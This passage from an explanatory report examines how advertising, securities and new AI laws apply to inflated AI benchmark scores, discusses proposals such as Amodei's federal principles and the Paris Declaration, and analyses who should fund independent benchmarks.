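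New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Advertising and securities law

Ordinary consumer law applies to misleading benchmark scores for AI models, as it does to misleading claims about other products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

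The FTC applied this rule to a test result in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. The developers had trained the underlying model to classify academic writing, but Workado sold it as suitable for blog posts and much else. The company settled without paying a fine. It may no longer make such claims without reliable evidence, and it had to notify its customers.

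The FTC treated Workado's failure of construct validity as deception. The 45-point gap made the case easy, and Workado had no footnote to point to. Large developers usually disclose unusual test conditions somewhere in their launch posts. American regulators don't accept fine print that contradicts a headline, but a footnote that only qualifies one is harder to challenge. OpenAI disclosed the changed settings behind Astra's 99.9%, and both numbers in its table were accurate, so a regulator would have to argue that putting them side by side misled people. A regulator would have a stronger case over Llama 4 Maverick, because Meta advertised a score from a model that its users couldn't download. Meta could still cite the words "experimental chat version" in its defence.

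European law is more explicit. The directive on unfair commercial practices bars traders from misrepresenting the "results and material features of tests" to consumers, and a separate directive uses the same words for advertising to businesses. An authority could, without a new AI law, challenge a score that a company had obtained under undisclosed conditions, but it would need staff who could tell that the conditions were unusual.

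In the United States, competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act. In a 1992 dispute between the motor oil companies Castrol and Quaker State, a federal appeals court held that when a company advertises that tests prove a claim, a rival can win by showing that the tests don't support it, without proving the claim false. An AI company could use this rule against an inflated comparison, but its own test results would face the same scrutiny, which may be why rivals usually complain on social media instead.

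Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people were helping with the great majority of orders. The claimed milestone was full automation, and the public had no benchmark to check it against.

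Investors who sue for damages must prove more than a regulator. They must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. A fall in the share price when outsiders corrected a score would be useful evidence of the loss. A specific figure such as "99.9%" is a statement of fact, but vague enthusiasm such as "Welcome to the AGI era" is probably safe, because courts normally treat it as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on.

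### Amodei's plan and the Paris Call

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The plan would legally require the kind of access that companies now give METR voluntarily. None of the principles concerns advertising, but an embedded evaluator could count how many variants a company tested before publishing a score, which nobody outside the company can do now.

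Critics think a leading company is writing its own rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules in its own favour. Karpf favours regulation from outside the industry, which is nearly the opposite of the remedy Sacks wants.

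Regulatory capture is a danger. A $5 million audit is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up, and established companies would have the most influence over what auditors look for. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as California does for its stricter duties. They can also let a public body choose the evaluators and set their fees, so that a company can't replace one it finds difficult. When an established company proposes a rule, that is a reason to read it carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

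The Paris Call is broader and weaker. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed it on 9 November, including Britain, France, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta aren't on the list. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, apparently without exception, but they commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.

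Those qualifications let a company carry on as before, and the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no real force (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format may be its most useful part for comparing models. The signatories also want a public repository, which could include benchmarking tools. If it included test questions still in use, developers could train on them.

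### Who should pay for benchmarks

Good benchmarks cost money, and the people who benefit mostly don't pay. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat this as a market failure. They describe a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is a consistent bias, such as the gain from preparing for the test, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity. B falls over time. A question best separates the leading models when its difficulty is close to their ability, so it loses its value as they improve, and sooner if developers learn to predict it. Somebody has to keep writing new questions, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever more steeply with their difficulty.

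Buyers, regulators and researchers all benefit from a better benchmark, but its maker captures only a fraction of that benefit, α. It therefore stops spending when

α × (benefit to society from the next euro) = 1 euro

If α is 10%, the maker stops spending when another euro would still bring society €10 of benefit. Nobody has measured α. The conclusion that private makers spend too little follows directly from the assumption that α is below 1, so the argument doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

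Developers may fund benchmarks when the public doesn't, and they can get something in return. OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath came with access to most of the problems. Esposito and Zhang add that a company can shape a benchmark by influencing which abilities it covers and when its makers retire it, even if the company never touches the scoring. They recommend publicly funded institutes, independent of the companies they test, that would keep questions secret while in use but publish their methods, governance and question writers' credentials.

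Their evidence on cost comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. One of the two authors works for a firm in that business. In data on more than 1,000 professionals, people earned 15% to 25% more an hour on such tasks than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that the relevant expertise is scarce, but a company that sells expert labour has an interest in the conclusion that governments should buy more of it.

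Useful questions don't always have to come from elite experts. The first models to try ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could play. Its designers needed ingenuity, but not a rare specialist for every question.

More public money also wouldn't automatically remove the effect of targeting. In the equation, a higher B shrinks the random error but doesn't change ξ. An institute would have to spend part of its budget on detecting or preventing preparation, for example on audits for leaked questions and on new kinds of task.

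Wohnig and colleagues would give control to a community instead of a government institute. In PeerBench, their proposed system, many independent validators write questions and register a digital fingerprint of them in advance, so nobody can change them later without being noticed. Models take the test in a sealed environment, and the validators then reveal a random sample of questions for others to check. Entrants pay only for computing. The sealed test would require companies to run their most valuable models on someone else's machines, which most have refused to do. Companies could also try to recruit friendly validators.

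The same paper cites the credit-rating agency Moody's as an example of the oversight that financial markets rely on. Moody's is a poor example, because the companies that issue bonds pay it to rate them. In 2017 it agreed to pay almost $864 million to settle US allegations that it had inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An evaluator that AI developers could choose and pay would have the same temptation to inflate its ratings.

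An official test would also become a more valuable target than any private one, because a good score could bring permission to sell as well as publicity. To pass the official emissions test, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise it and switch on their full pollution controls only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, found the difference in emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI institute could similarly compare a model's official score with its results on real work, and keep secret which work it had chosen until the test was over.
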